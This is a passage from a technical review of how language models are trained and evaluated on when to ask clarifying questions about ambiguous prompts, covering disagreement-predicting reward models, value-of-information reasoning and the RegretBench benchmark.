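We would expect this reward to produce needless questions. The training dialogues start from questions with missing details or false claims, and answering before the last turn always loses 2.0, so the policy never earns anything for answering a clear question right away. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can tune. An obvious way to tune it would be to add complete questions to the training data and reward immediate answers to them. The precision reward and the tie rule for double-turn labels already discourage unnecessary readings and questions, though neither prevented all of them.

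### Reward models that predict disagreement

For the rewards above, someone has to prepare a list of valid answers or missing details for each training question. A trained reward model can score answers to any prompt without such a list. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues extended such a model so that it also predicts how much raters will disagree.

Their mean-and-variance model gives each answer two numbers, an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats raters' scores as draws from a normal distribution. For answers A and B, the difference between the scores then follows

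r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where the second term is the variance and ρ is the correlation between a rater's scores for the two answers. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the raters' votes.

Suppose A's average is 0.5 higher than B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of raters will significantly prefer A and almost nobody will significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, the model predicts 37% for A and 25% for B. An ordinary margin would be the same in both cases.

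To flag a disputed pair, the researchers compute

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close compared with the spread. The AUROC for spotting sharp disagreement was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The ordinary reward models had all scored below 0.5. The mean-and-variance model also predicted raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary model trained on merged labels, at about 66% on MultiPref, so the extra information didn't make it worse at its main task.

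The formula is imperfect for ambiguous prompts because the researchers set ρ from the share of raters who declared a tie, so it can't be negative. But raters who like the Holloway answer because they have the 1967 film in mind will dislike the Johansson answer, so the true correlation is close to −1. The model can compensate only by increasing both standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy with these models, but they suggest that developers could remove divisive cases from RLHF or handle them specially. One option is to use μ − kσ as the reward, where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose 60% of raters give the Holloway answer a 5 and the rest give it a 1, everyone gives the two-film answer a 3, and everyone gives the vague answer a 2. The Holloway answer has an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96. It scores highest when k = 0,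 but the two-film answer overtakes it when k reaches about 0.2, and the vague answer does too above about 0.7. A policy that rarely produces two-film answers could then learn to be vague, so developers would have to choose k carefully.

Another option is to use the variance only as a signal. When predicted disagreement is high, training could switch to rewarding answers that cover several readings or ask a clarifying question. The signal is still too weak to rely on, because an AUROC of 0.615 means the model predicts more disagreement for an agreed pair than for a disputed one almost 40% of the time. Most disputes in the two datasets also had causes other than ambiguity, so a clarifying question would often make no sense.

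### The price of asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* offers a way to decide whether a question is worth asking. The assistant estimates the value of answering right away, and it simulates the user's reply to estimate the expected value of answering after it asks. It asks only if that expected value, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of answering right away.

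The method also accounts for users correcting a wrong answer. In our 60/40 example, asking about the films was worth 0.7 and the Holloway answer 0.6. If a correction lowers the value by 0.3, the same as a question, the Holloway answer satisfies 60% of askers immediately and the other 40% after a correction, so it is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.88. Answering first is then better than asking, as long as the user notices the mistake, which is more likely if the answer states its assumption.

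The paper tested the method on ambiguous questions with simulated users. With GPT-5.4 mini, methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as this one to give answers of similar quality. On household tasks with hidden preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method involves no training, so developers can change when a chatbot asks questions without changing the reward model. Having models reason for longer didn't have this effect, and GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

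Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, turned the price of asking into a benchmark called RegretBench. Each dialogue gets

reward = success − λ × length − penalties

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the reading the user meant and 0 otherwise. Length is the number of tokens the assistant writes, and λ is a fixed deduction per token. The penalties cover, for example, questions that don't distinguish between the readings and questions asked after the meaning is already clear. Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the assistant's reward. The planner is a program that can see the benchmark's list of readings when it chooses its questions.

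GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right reading about equally often, in 79.3% and 79.5% of dialogues. But GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and received a reward of 0.66, while Scout asked 2.1 and received 0.44. About half of the difference in reward came from longer text and half from penalties. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, succeeded in 74.5% of dialogues but received a reward of −4.24. It asked about four questions per dialogue, but it wrote more than ten times as much per turn as GPT-4.1, so the number of questions explains only part of its score. A different λ could change the ranking, and people may mind an extra question more or less than the benchmark's scoring reflects.

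Two features of the benchmark limit how well its results apply to the Jungle Book question. Like the double-turn labels, it treats all readings as equally likely, which overstates the value of asking a clarifying question when nearly everyone means the same thing. Ta and colleagues also kept only questions whose wording shows that they need clarifying, so an assistant that does well may still miss an ambiguity that only somebody who knows both films would notice.

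Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, even when a prompt leaves out a lot. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that a coding agent's success rate on incomplete bug reports often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. They trained a small model with rewards for asking about details that matter to the fix and that users can supply. With an average of 3.0 questions per report from this model, the agent solved as many problems as it did with 5.1 from GPT-5.

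### Unhelpful users and missing readings

In most of these experiments, the simulated user answers any sensible question correctly. Real users may not know the answer or may ignore the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues partly address this by counting a question as answerable only if the complete bug report contains the answer, but this still assumes that users know everything in the report.

Ta and colleagues varied how users behaved towards two models. When users were vague instead of cooperative, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions, its success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1%, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate stayed at about 77%, but its reward fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53. A policy trained only on cooperative users may learn to rely on more informative replies than real users will give. The two-film answer avoids this problem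 because it needs no reply.

The need to know the readings in advance is harder to avoid. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* suggests using the different answers that annotators give when they disagree, which are much easier to collect than written interpretations. But these sets of answers are often incomplete. When AmbigQA's annotators looked specifically for other readings of NQ-Open questions, they found 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous ones as NQ-Open had.

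A reading missing from the data can reverse what the reward encourages. If all the annotators know only the 1967 film, the Jungle Book question has one valid answer in the data and counts as clear. The policy then gets 1 for "Sterling Holloway" and 0.5 for the two-film answer, so a reward designed to encourage several readings trains it to commit to one. Double-turn labels fail in a similar way when there is only one simulated user. The direct answer scores 1, and a clarifying question can at best match that score, in which case it still loses.

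Language models can suggest readings that annotators missed. Zhang, Knox and Choi's final Llama 2 policy had an F1 of 25.9 when they built their example questions from answers collected by people, 28.3 when they used answers sampled from Llama 2, and 32.8 when they used both. The value-of-information method also gets its readings from a language model. Neither approach helps with a film the model has never learned about. An assistant that knows only the 1967 film would put all the weight on that reading, calculate that asking a question has no value, and answer "Sterling Holloway".
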